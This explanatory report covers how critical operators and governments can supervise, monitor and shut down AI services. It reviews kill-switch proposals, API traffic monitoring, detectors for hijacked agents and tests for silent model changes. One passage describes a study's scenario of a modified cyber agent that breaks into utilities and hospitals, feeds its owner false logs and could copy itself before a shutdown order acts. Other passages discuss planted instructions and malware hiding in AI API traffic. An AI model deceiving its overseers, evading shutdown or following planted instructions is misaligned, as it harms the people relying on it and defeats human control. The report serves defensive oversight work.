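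Health regulation deals more directly with changes to AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan for future changes, including how it will test them. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application, but other significant changes generally need another review. Hospitals get this protection without having to negotiate for it. It applies to medical devices, so it probably doesn't cover a general model that drafts discharge letters. The FDA also supervises the device maker even when another company supplies the underlying model. HIPAA, the health privacy law in the table, gives a company that handles patient data up to 60 days to tell the hospital about a data breach, but this rule doesn't cover a model that starts giving worse advice.

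The US government has used its power as a buyer instead. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's budget office told federal agencies to guard against dependence on a single AI vendor, prevent training on government data without consent, and seek notice before a vendor adds new AI features. A government that spends billions on software can get such terms, and a vendor that has already written them for one customer may offer them to others. The water utility doesn't get them automatically, because it isn't a federal agency.

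The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes designating AI itself as a critical sector. It applies criteria from CISA's framework for recognising critical infrastructure, including whether disruption would seriously harm security, the economy or public health, and whether existing frameworks manage the sector's risks. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes the plan to give CISA the lead on cybersecurity, and notes that this would probably be bureaucratically difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have major roles in AI policy. A designation would bring federal resources and help companies share information, but a water utility would gain little unless AI providers also had enforceable duties towards their customers.

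### Slow rules and partial sight

These regimes took a long time to build. The EU adopted DORA in December 2022 and named its first critical providers almost three years later. In June 2023, Parliament gave the UK Treasury the power to designate critical providers, and the first designations took effect in July 2026. According to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026), the UK regulators are still consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight.

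Supporters can answer that a supervisor doesn't need a new law for every model. A duty to report serious incidents within a few days would apply equally to this year's agents and next year's. Rules that specify a technical test become outdated much faster, because developers may change how they train models before the rules take effect.

The harder objection is that a supervisor depends largely on records that the provider creates. If the provider's monitoring misses an agent's behaviour, those records will not show it. In July, OpenAI began its security response to the Hugging Face breach only after the service that its agents were using to exchange messages had become unstable and stopped. OpenAI has called for structured safety documentation to be required before frontier training runs continue, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* accepts that the arguments in such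 documentation will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

A supervisor can spot a pattern across customers that the provider and each customer might miss. Suppose forty utilities each receive one strange pump plan in the same week. Each utility might blame a faulty sensor, and the provider might see forty unrelated complaints or never hear of them. An authority that receives all forty reports can ask what changed that week and demand the provider's logs. This works only if utilities report small oddities, which current incident rules generally don't require.

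Supervision can also make operators careless. A bank may treat a provider's designation as a mark of approval and test less. UK officials have tried to prevent this, and Wraight reports that financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers. The bank still has to cap the number of payments the model can block and decide what happens when the model reaches that cap.

### A public off switch

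Some lawmakers want officials to be able to stop an AI system altogether. Stan describes competing American proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Homeland Security secretary order that a dangerous system be slowed or shut down. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked that bill in September. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 18 September telling state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and regularly check that it works.

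Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would turn off and what would justify using it. The second question matters most to a utility. "Stop the model" could mean halting one runaway agent, one version of a model or everything the provider sells, and only the first would leave the pump service running.

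The order may be harder to carry out than to give. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system quickly enough. It sets out six steps for stopping a system, the last of which is cutting its power. The final column here applies those steps to the water utility.

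| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail | What the utility could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | Nothing |
| Cut network access and revoke credentials | Developer or cloud company | The system has credentials that nobody knows about | The service, if it shares those credentials or that network |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control | Every use of that model |
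| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control | Any software hosted there, including ordinary programs |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed route keeps it online | The same software |
| Cut power from the grid | Electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system moves abroad | The same software, and possibly local power |

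The first physical obstacle is finding the machines. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so it can happen in many smaller and less visible places. Cutting the power may not work either, because data centres have backup generators and batteries. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running after they lost their grid connection. They consider a court order the realistic route if private companies won't act, and cutting grid power a weak fallback. But a court takes time, and an agent that can copy itself elsewhere may do so before the court acts.

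The paper illustrates the need with a modified cyber agent that a mid-sized company runs in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, while feeding its owner false logs. The original developer has no control over the modified agent. In that situation, even a water utility that had never bought an AI service would want the state to have a working switch. The paper criticises current proposals for settling who may decide to stop a system but neglecting how anyone would do it.

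A working shutdown switch is itself a danger because, if several hospitals and utilities use the same model, one order cuts them all off at once, even if the alarm was false. An attacker might forge an order or provoke a genuine one. Officials could also use the power for leverage. A legal right to stop Anthropic's models would have raised the stakes in the company's contract dispute with the Pentagon. In June 2026, customers saw how suddenly a government can make a service unavailable through an export-control order.

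A stop order could name the model version and data centres it covers, and the government could warn critical customers before the order took effect. Even an hour's notice would let the utility load a fresh pumping schedule into its local controllers and let a hospital call in another radiologist. But a dangerous agent could use the same hour to copy itself. If officials gave no notice and the provider halted its commercial services within 35 seconds, the utility would probably notice only when the next pump plan failed to arrive, up to fifteen minutes later.

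## What monitoring API traffic can and cannot reveal

An operator can easily notice a missing pump plan, but a bad plan that arrives on time looks like normal traffic, and a request made with a stolen key may too. The operator catches these only if it keeps the right records and compares them with what should have happened.

An operator can record its API traffic at three levels of detail. Connection data covers where each connection goes, when it occurs and how much data it carries. Request data adds the caller, the model, the number of tokens, the cost and any errors. Content is the text itself, including prompts, answers and tool calls.

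| Depth | What it can show | What it misses | Privacy and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection data | A machine contacting an AI provider for no good reason, an unusually large upload, an outage | What anyone asked or received | Tiny records, though they reveal working patterns |
| Request data | A stolen key in use at night, an agent stuck in a loop, a rise in errors | A harmful request of ordinary size and cost | Small records that show what each employee uses |
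| Content | Planted instructions, sensitive data leaving, a tool call unrelated to the task | A wrong but plausible value, and anything that happens inside the provider | The full text, with any secrets in it |

### Connection data

When the gateway is the only machine allowed to contact AI providers, a call from any other machine is a warning sign, and the firewall can log it without decrypting the traffic.

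Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware inside a company's network that received commands and returned results through an OpenAI API, so its traffic resembled that of any program that uses AI. Microsoft's investigators found the malware in July 2025 by examining programs on the affected machines, after the intruders had been in the network for several months. OpenAI then disabled an API key and account that the intruders had probably used.

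A list of destinations would have shown only calls to a well-known company. Microsoft therefore offers a search that shows which programs contact the API, from how many devices and on how many days. A programming tool with no AI features that calls OpenAI every day would stand out. At the water utility, the firewall would have blocked the calls unless the malware had reached the gateway.

Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that network records don't show which program opened a connection. Matching connections to programs requires records from the machines themselves. Some providers share delivery networks with unrelated services, and a relay can offer a model under an innocuous name. Network records also omit laptops outside the company network and models that run locally.

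Canale and Soulis built a detector that runs on Windows machines. They tested it on 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads, some of which behaved like agents but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged all of these lookalikes. The new detector, which also checks which service a program connects to, flagged none of them. It found every agent in most runs, but detected an intermittently active agent in only about a third of scans. The test used a single workstation, so it is better evidence of where each method fails than of how often it fails.

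The size and timing of encrypted messages also give some idea of what an agent is doing. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 3,114 agent runs and used them to test 13 existing methods of classifying encrypted traffic. All 13 were more than 90% accurate at telling malicious runs from harmless ones. However, 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so a method that never raised an alarm would also have been 90% accurate. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the 20 malicious runs. One of the better ones caught 17 and wrongly flagged two harmless runs. Misuse is hardest to spot when it follows the same steps as ordinary work, as writing attack code probably does.

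An eavesdropper can use the same clues. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) found that encrypted traffic often reveals the topic of a conversation with an AI model. The study tested 28 models with questions about one sensitive topic, mixed with unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, it estimates that an eavesdropper could identify 5% to 20% of the conversations on the sensitive topic without a false alarm if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one.

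Microsoft's own summary of the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), cautions that these figures are projections from limited test data. It reports that OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI have added protections, and that the protection on Microsoft's cloud removes the practical risk. McDonald and Bar Or are more cautious, because none of the three defences they tested gave complete protection. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) collects 60,000 exchanges with AI models and 2,838 runs by groups of agents for further study.

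The leak affects answers that arrive piece by piece as the model writes them. The utility can reduce the risk by requesting each answer in one piece. It loses nothing by doing so, because nobody reads the 6 a.m. alarm summary while it is being written.

### Request data

Soto's *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head*, a guide from the security software company Splunk, suggests checking a gateway's records for activity outside working hours, high token counts, repeated retries and calls to unexpected models. These checks suit the water utility because its traffic is regular. The alarm program makes at most three requests a day, so a fourth at two in the morning means a bug or a stolen credential. An agent stuck in a loop causes a jump in token counts that is visible weeks before the bill arrives.

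The gateway should write exactly one record per request, as Sasidharan and colleagues designed PayPal's to do, because missing or duplicate records would distort any later comparison. These records need little storage. At 500 bytes each, records for a million requests take up half a gigabyte.

But the length and cost of a response don't show whether a pump plan is good or bad. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much worse detectors perform when they don't read the text. It used AUROC, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for one that ranks every attack above every harmless session. A detector that used only the names of the tools, the length of the replies and a short code for the inputs scored about 0.64. Detectors that read the inputs and replies scored between 0.89 and 0.975.

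### Content

Staff who can read the text of API traffic can see that a contractor's fault report contained instructions for the model, or that an answer included a tool call unrelated to the request. Small changes remain hard to spot. In one of Zavrak's tests, a detector caught 87% of attacks that altered both the inputs to a tool and its replies, but only 37% of those that altered an input alone. The second figure is rough because it comes from only 57 test sessions, but a low rate is plausible. A request to stop pump 14 looks as ordinary as a request to stop pump 41, and only someone who knows the state of the plant can tell which is wrong.

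The text takes up more storage than the other records. At about four bytes per token, PayPal's 200 billion tokens a day would require roughly 800 gigabytes of storage daily. The water utility would need only a few megabytes a day.

For the utility, theft of the log is a bigger worry than the log's size. Natanzi and Tang list logs among the places private data can leak from, and the attackers they plan for include insiders who abuse their access to logs. Soto mentions recording a fingerprint or a category for each prompt. A fingerprint shows whether two prompts were identical, but nobody can read a planted instruction from it.

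### From records to alerts

Detection starts with a baseline for each application. The pump-speed program sends 96 requests a day at regular intervals, but the same pattern from the alarm program would be suspicious. The utility might record a month of normal traffic for each program, noting the number of requests, tokens per request, hours of use and tools called. It has to be reasonably sure that no intruder was active during that month. The intruders in the SesameOp case were present for months, and a baseline recorded then could have included their traffic as normal.

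Fixed rules come next. Most of them follow directly from the permissions, so they need no statistics:

| Event | Possible causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm program, which may only read, asks to write something | Planted instructions, a stolen credential or a faulty update | The gateway blocks the request and alerts security staff at once |
| A machine other than the gateway contacts an AI provider | An undeclared AI feature, an employee's own tool or malware | The firewall blocks the call, and staff identify the program that day |
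| A draft maintenance order names equipment that isn't in the inspection note | An invented detail or planted instructions | The office system holds the draft for a planner |
| No pump plan arrives for 20 minutes | An outage or a broken connection | Local controllers follow the stored schedule, and the duty engineer gets a message |
| A pump speed changes without a matching plan in the log | Someone has bypassed the gateway, or the log has failed | Local controllers take over, and the duty engineer gets a call |

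Such rules rarely raise false alarms, but they catch only what someone anticipated. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) illustrates this with login records rather than AI traffic. Two security tools, Wazuh and OpenSearch, wrongly flagged no more than 4.2% of normal cases but missed about 70% of abnormal ones. A language model missed only 12%. These percentages are imprecise because the reported error counts imply a test of only about 75 cases.

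Statistical scoring can flag unusual traffic that no rule describes. Suppose the alarm program's requests average 60,000 tokens, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 8,000. After a stormy night with 7,500 alarms instead of the usual 4,000, the request is 112,500 tokens, which is more than six standard deviations above the average and triggers a false alert. Tokens per alarm would be a better measure, because it is 15 on both usual and stormy nights. A planted instruction of 50 tokens would be too short to stand out on either measure.

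The storm also shows why the utility needs to compare AI traffic with data from its own systems. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that some behaviour is abnormal only in relation to what the agent was supposed to do. An instruction to run every pump at full speed is sensible during a large fire but dangerous when the reservoirs are full. The monitoring software needs both the tool call and the reservoir levels to tell the difference.

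Finally, the alert goes to a person who can act on it. It should include the program, the rule or measure that triggered it, the preceding requests and any change in the plant, because a duty engineer can't do much with only "anomaly score 0.93".

### The theft of Drift's credentials

Drift is an AI chat agent that Salesloft sells to businesses for their websites. It held credentials for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Google's account of the incident, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that an intruder used stolen Drift credentials to export data from many of these accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

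One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. Combined with Google's account, it runs as follows:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The intruder logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with Drift's credential |
| 13–16 August | The intruder explores the account and counts the support cases |
| 17 August | The intruder exports the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job |
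| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's credentials for all customers |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare |
| 26 August | Google publishes a warning to users of the Salesforce connection |
| 28 August | Google extends the warning to everything connected to Drift |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

Cloudflare had more than four days to notice the intruder between the first login and the export, but it learned of the theft from its suppliers six days after the export. Salesloft had posted a notice on its website on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't know then that it was affected. Google didn't state in its account who first noticed the theft.

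Cloudflare later reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs, even though the intruder had deleted the export job. It searched the stolen text for secrets, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

An AI gateway at Cloudflare would have recorded none of the theft, because the intruder accessed Salesforce directly with a credential that Drift held. The evidence was in Salesforce's logs. Cloudflare now urges companies to watch for large exports and logins from unfamiliar places. It also urges them to collect logs of what one outside service does inside another, although it admits these can be hard to get.

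The water utility would face the same danger if it gave a maintenance vendor's AI service a login to its maintenance database. The database could raise an alert when that login is used from a new address, and it could limit releases to 500 records an hour. An alert about the export would not be enough on its own, since few people could respond within three minutes.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

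Suppose a bank makes one million calls a day to external models, and one of those calls is harmful. Its detector catches 99% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, it produces about 1,000 false alerts and one true alert a day. At five minutes per alert, checking them takes 83 hours, which is more than ten people can do in a working day.

The general formula is:

share of alerts that are true = (h × d) ÷ (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

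Here h is the share of calls that are harmful, d is the share of harmful calls that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless calls that it flags. When h is tiny, f matters far more than d. Raising d from 99% to 100% hardly changes the result, but cutting f to 0.01% reduces false alerts to 100 a day.

Narrow permissions help by reducing the number of calls that could do the harm in question. Suppose the bank is worried about unauthorised actions, and 980,000 of its calls have no write access. It can then run the detector on the other 20,000. Fixed rules can settle most of those, for example by rejecting any action outside the permitted range and accepting small ones that staff can easily reverse. If 500 calls remain for the detector, the numbers look like this:

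| Calls the detector checks | False alerts a day | False alerts for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| The 20,000 that can write | 20 | About 20 |
| The 500 that fixed rules can't settle | 0.5 | About 0.5 |

The last row assumes that the harmful call is one of the 500. A call that leaks customer data in a summary needs no write access, so this detector never checks it. One harmful call a day is also a high rate to assume. If there were only one a year, the bank would still get more than 180 false alerts for each true one, but one analyst could handle an alert every other day.

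The water utility makes at most 349 requests a day, so the same detector would give it one false alert about every three days. But a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is far better than most measured results. The most accurate detectors in Zavrak's main test wrongly flagged 7% to 19% of harmless sessions. If each of the utility's requests counted as a session, that would mean 24 to 66 false alerts a day.

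### What the 2026 studies measured

Few studies have yet examined anomaly detection on AI traffic, and most use artificial tasks instead of records from working organisations. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports finding eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked or abnormal agents. Where the tests mixed attacks or anomalies with harmless cases, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. None of the eleven showed how results change as attacks become rarer.

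Abbasi and colleagues then tested this themselves. Even with an AUROC of 0.879, one of their detectors produced 12 false alerts for each true one when 2% of sessions contained attacks. If only 0.1% did, it would produce about 250 false alerts for each true one.

Detectors also struggled with unfamiliar agents. None trained on one set of agent runs did better than guessing on another set, even though the best had been nearly perfect on runs like those it was trained on. It had apparently learned quirks of how researchers generated the data. Unfamiliar tools also caused false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools, the detector that scored 0.879 flagged 66% of harmless runs, up from 19%. A utility that buys a detector, or gives its agent new tools, can't rely on the alert threshold that came with the product.

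A language model may do better as a monitor. AlignmentCheck, from Meta, gives a model the user's request and the agent's actions, and asks whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. Although it wasn't trained on either set of runs, it scored about 0.93 on the set where the others did no better than chance. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck on that set, so the score may be inflated. Most of its alerts would still be false if attacks occurred in 2% of sessions. An open-weight model running AlignmentCheck would raise about nine false alerts for each true one, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would raise about two on one set of runs and 17 on the other. An operator that uses a model this way should get it from a different provider or run it on its own machines, because one outage could otherwise disable both the service and its monitor.

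Monitoring can also detect a problem too late. Zavrak scored sessions only after they had finished, as did Abbasi and colleagues. That works for an audit but would not stop a bad pump plan. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) studied detection while agents were still running, using 2,823 live runs. At the same false-alarm limit, the detection method caught 57% of failures in one comparison, where agents typically continued for eight steps after the failure began, and 38% in another, where they continued for four. The pump-speed service sends its whole plan in one tool call, so there may be no later steps to examine before the pumps respond.

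The utility can measure how well its monitoring works by sending harmless test requests. Once a week, at a random hour, a program could use the alarm-summary credential to request a write to a dummy record. After a year, the utility would know how many of the 52 requests raised an alert and how long someone took to respond to each alert.

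## Whether a customer can tell that the model has changed

The water utility can't tell from its traffic records whether the model has changed. Tomorrow's 96 pump plans could all arrive on time, in the right format and within every limit, and still come from a different model than the one its engineers tested. To detect an unannounced change, the utility has to test the model's answers, and the available tests detect broad changes much more easily than narrow ones.

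### Why providers change models without notice

A hosted AI service consists of model weights, standing instructions, safety filters, settings that control word choice, and the software and machines that run them. Providers change these parts at different times and for different reasons, often without changing the service's name.

AI providers sometimes install a new version of a model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and users found that it had started agreeing with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) that the model kept the same name throughout, so users couldn't tell which version was answering them.

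Providers also change models to cut costs. A provider can store each weight in one byte instead of two, a form of quantisation, which halves the memory the model needs and slightly changes its answers. When demand is high, it can also route some requests to a smaller model. It may add a safety filter after someone discovers a trick for getting forbidden answers, and the filter may block legitimate questions too.

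Some changes are mistakes or sabotage. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered standing instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

### What a pinned version name guarantees

Customers can avoid some of these changes by using a pinned name, which refers to one version of a model. An alias points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. For example, OpenAI moved its alias "chat-latest" to a newer model in October 2026. A utility should use only pinned names for its pump plans.

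Even a pinned model name fixes only part of the service. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a model's name won't change, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can. According to the same page, a customer who notices different behaviour under an unchanged name should suspect an infrastructure update first.

Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates that a customer's software can look up, and it advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models before switching.

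OpenAI's older interface also returns a code, called a system fingerprint, that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer. To test whether customers could rely on it, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, four of them pinned, between March and May 2026. The answers from each name carried between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of any name's answers. Many of the codes may only reflect different machines, so they don't show that the answers got worse. But an alert triggered by every change of code would go off almost constantly. OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

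### Two hundred fixed prompts

The simplest test is to ask the same questions regularly and check the answers. The water utility could take 200 old alarm logs, inspection notes and sets of reservoir readings, and write a rule for what counts as an acceptable answer to each.

Suppose 192 answers (96%) are acceptable when the utility adopts the model, and 180 (90%) are acceptable today. The usual test divides the fall by the variation expected from chance:

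z = (0.96 − 0.90) ÷ √(2 × 0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 200) = 2.35

Here 0.93 is the average of the two rates, and 0.07 is the corresponding failure rate. A z of 2.35 gives a p-value of about 0.02, so an unchanged model would produce a gap this large in about one comparison in fifty.

That looks convincing for a single comparison, but the utility makes one every day. If it raises an alarm whenever p is below 5%, an unchanged model will cause about 18 false alarms a year. With a threshold of 0.1%, it will cause fewer than one. But the stricter test would miss the fall to 90%, because it raises an alarm only if acceptable answers drop to 173 or fewer.

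A longer baseline solves much of this problem. If the 96% comes from a month of daily runs instead of a single run, the utility knows to expect about eight failures a day. The chance of 20 or more failures in a day is then about 0.02%, which is low enough to meet even the strict threshold.

Detecting smaller declines takes several days of results. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for the moment when a series of results shifts, where fewer false alarms mean slower detection. In one classic method, the utility keeps a running total. Each day it adds the number of failures above ten or subtracts the number below ten, but never lets the total fall below zero. If it raises an alarm when the total reaches 20, a fall to 90% takes about two days to detect and a fall to 94% about ten. False alarms would come more than a decade apart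 on average, provided that failures on an unchanged model are random.

The cost of testing depends on prompt length. An ordinary night's alarm log runs to 60,000 tokens, so sending 200 complete logs a day at $3 per million tokens would cost about $13,000 a year. Sending 1,000-token excerpts instead would cost about $220 a year, but wouldn't test whether the model still processes long logs properly.

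A model's overall score can also hide important changes. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) the same 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but performance got reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. A new model could likewise get worse at handling the utility's chlorine alarms even if its average score improved.

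The same score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small formatting errors. A stray heading might not matter to a planner reading a draft, but software that expects a station number and a speed may reject the whole answer because of it.

Xu and Wu cite earlier work on smaller models in which asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes. The utility should therefore repeat its most important prompts several times. It also needs some new prompts, because *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) warns that fixed public prompts can end up in training data.

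### Comparing answers in bulk

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. The test does not need a rule for what makes an answer good, and some tasks have no simple one. They collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from each source, then counted how often two answers had the same token in the same position. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the models probably differ. Shuffling the answers between the two sets shows how large a gap chance alone would produce.

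In trials with known alterations, such as quantisation, the test typically caught 77.4% of cases, with a 5% false alarm rate. Gao and colleagues then used it on 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company offers a particular model) that served Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model's would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All the endpoints run by Together AI passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company.

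The comparison worked because Meta publishes its weights. A customer of a closed model has no published weights to check against and can only compare the model's current answers with saved ones. If the model was already faulty when the customer saved those answers, this test will not reveal the fault.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) obtained much weaker results for quantised models. Programs trained to recognise a model by its writing did no better than guessing at telling a quantised copy from the original. The test from Gao and colleagues detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger ones, but when a provider diverted only 20% of requests to the quantised copy, detection fell to about the false-alarm rate.

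Quantisation may be hard to detect partly because it does little harm. On one general knowledge exam, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 78.2% in its original format and 77.8% when quantised. A utility could reasonably accept that loss if its own tests showed nothing worse.

Resellers deserve closer checking because they may supply a different model from the one they sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared answers from three unofficial resellers with those of the official services. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed detectably from the originals on two sets of questions. A reseller that passes such a test could still give different answers to other questions. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) audited ten commercial gateways and found no disclosure of the practices it measured. A newer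 paper, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), tries to measure partial substitution by estimating what share of requests goes to another model.

### Tracking token probabilities

Before a model produces a token, it gives every possible next token a probability. Some APIs return the highest of these as logarithms, called log-probabilities. They reveal small changes that may not show in the model's text. For example, if the probability of "open" falls from 80% to 70%, the model will still usually write "open".

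Chauvin and colleagues send a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in reply. The token probabilities vary slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because the provider processes other customers' requests at the same time. The researchers therefore average several readings and test whether the averages have changed.

Researchers compared the methods on 290 altered copies they had made of five small open-weight models. The table gives each method's AUROC, an accuracy score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

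| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Yearly cost if run hourly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Share of correct answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of the answers | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

They then checked 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody confirmed the changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly.

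The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned them. Providers have some reason to withhold log-probabilities, because researchers have used them to extract confidential details of a model's design.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's text output. The method searches for short inputs to which the model has two almost equally likely first words. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these inputs it switches between the two. Even a tiny change in the weights can make one word more likely, and the other then stops appearing. The test needs three answers to each of five such inputs.

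Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One had a public explanation. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights, and recorded this in its changelog. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the first model and receiving the second. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint a year.

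Both methods detect that something has changed, but not whether the answers are worse, so they work best as a signal to test the answers again. The utility could run one of them every hour and repeat its 200 prompts whenever it detects a change, as well as once a week in case it misses one.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. At the time, Anthropic's *All models* said that versions with the same date were identical on every platform and did not change.

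| Fault | When | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | From 5 August, with a fix on 4 September | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | A wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code |
| Faulty word selection | From late August, with fixes on 4 and 12 September | A software change exposed a hidden compiler bug that could discard the most likely next word |

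The misrouting at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change at Anthropic on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

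Users noticed the problem before Anthropic did. Some complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, announced that the company had found the causes.

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases. These missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer can still pass. The evaluations were also noisy, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules that limit when engineers may read customers' conversations slowed the search further. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously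 on the systems customers use.

The utility's 200 daily prompts would probably have missed the early stage too. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, one or two prompts a day would have gone to the wrong server. Even if all of those had failed, the daily count of failures would have risen only from eight to nine or ten. At 16%, 32 prompts would have been misrouted. If half of those had failed, the utility would have seen about 24 failures in total, enough for a clear alarm, but if only one in ten had failed, it would have seen about 11. The test would also have had to run during the right hour, since the 16% figure applied to only one.

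The corrupted output would have been easier to catch. A program can check every answer for characters that don't belong in an English maintenance order, using very little computing power. Checks like this on real traffic can find intermittent faults that a daily test misses.

Anthropic traced a second decline, in spring 2026, to three changes in Claude Code and related tools built around the model, and said that the API was unaffected. According to LeadDev, the changes were a lower default level of reasoning from 4 March, a bug from 26 March that made the model lose its earlier reasoning, and a limit of 25 words between tool calls from 16 April, which Anthropic reversed after four days. An operator that tested only the API would have missed the decline, so one that buys AI inside another product has to test that product.

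### Hardware attestation

A provider could run the model in an enclave and use remote attestation to let the customer check the weights and software behind each answer. An attested gateway doesn't provide this check. The one built by Wang and Tian shows which model name it called, but not what the provider ran under that name.

The enclave's computing overhead looks manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one processor with 64 simultaneous requests, and the enclave reduced total output by less than 3%. The first word took 79 milliseconds to appear instead of 68. The overhead could be different for a model spread over many processors. Ristea and Mavroudis add that providers would need hardware support, a lot of engineering and a key management system that doesn't yet exist for AI services. Customers also can't force an unwilling provider to offer attestation.

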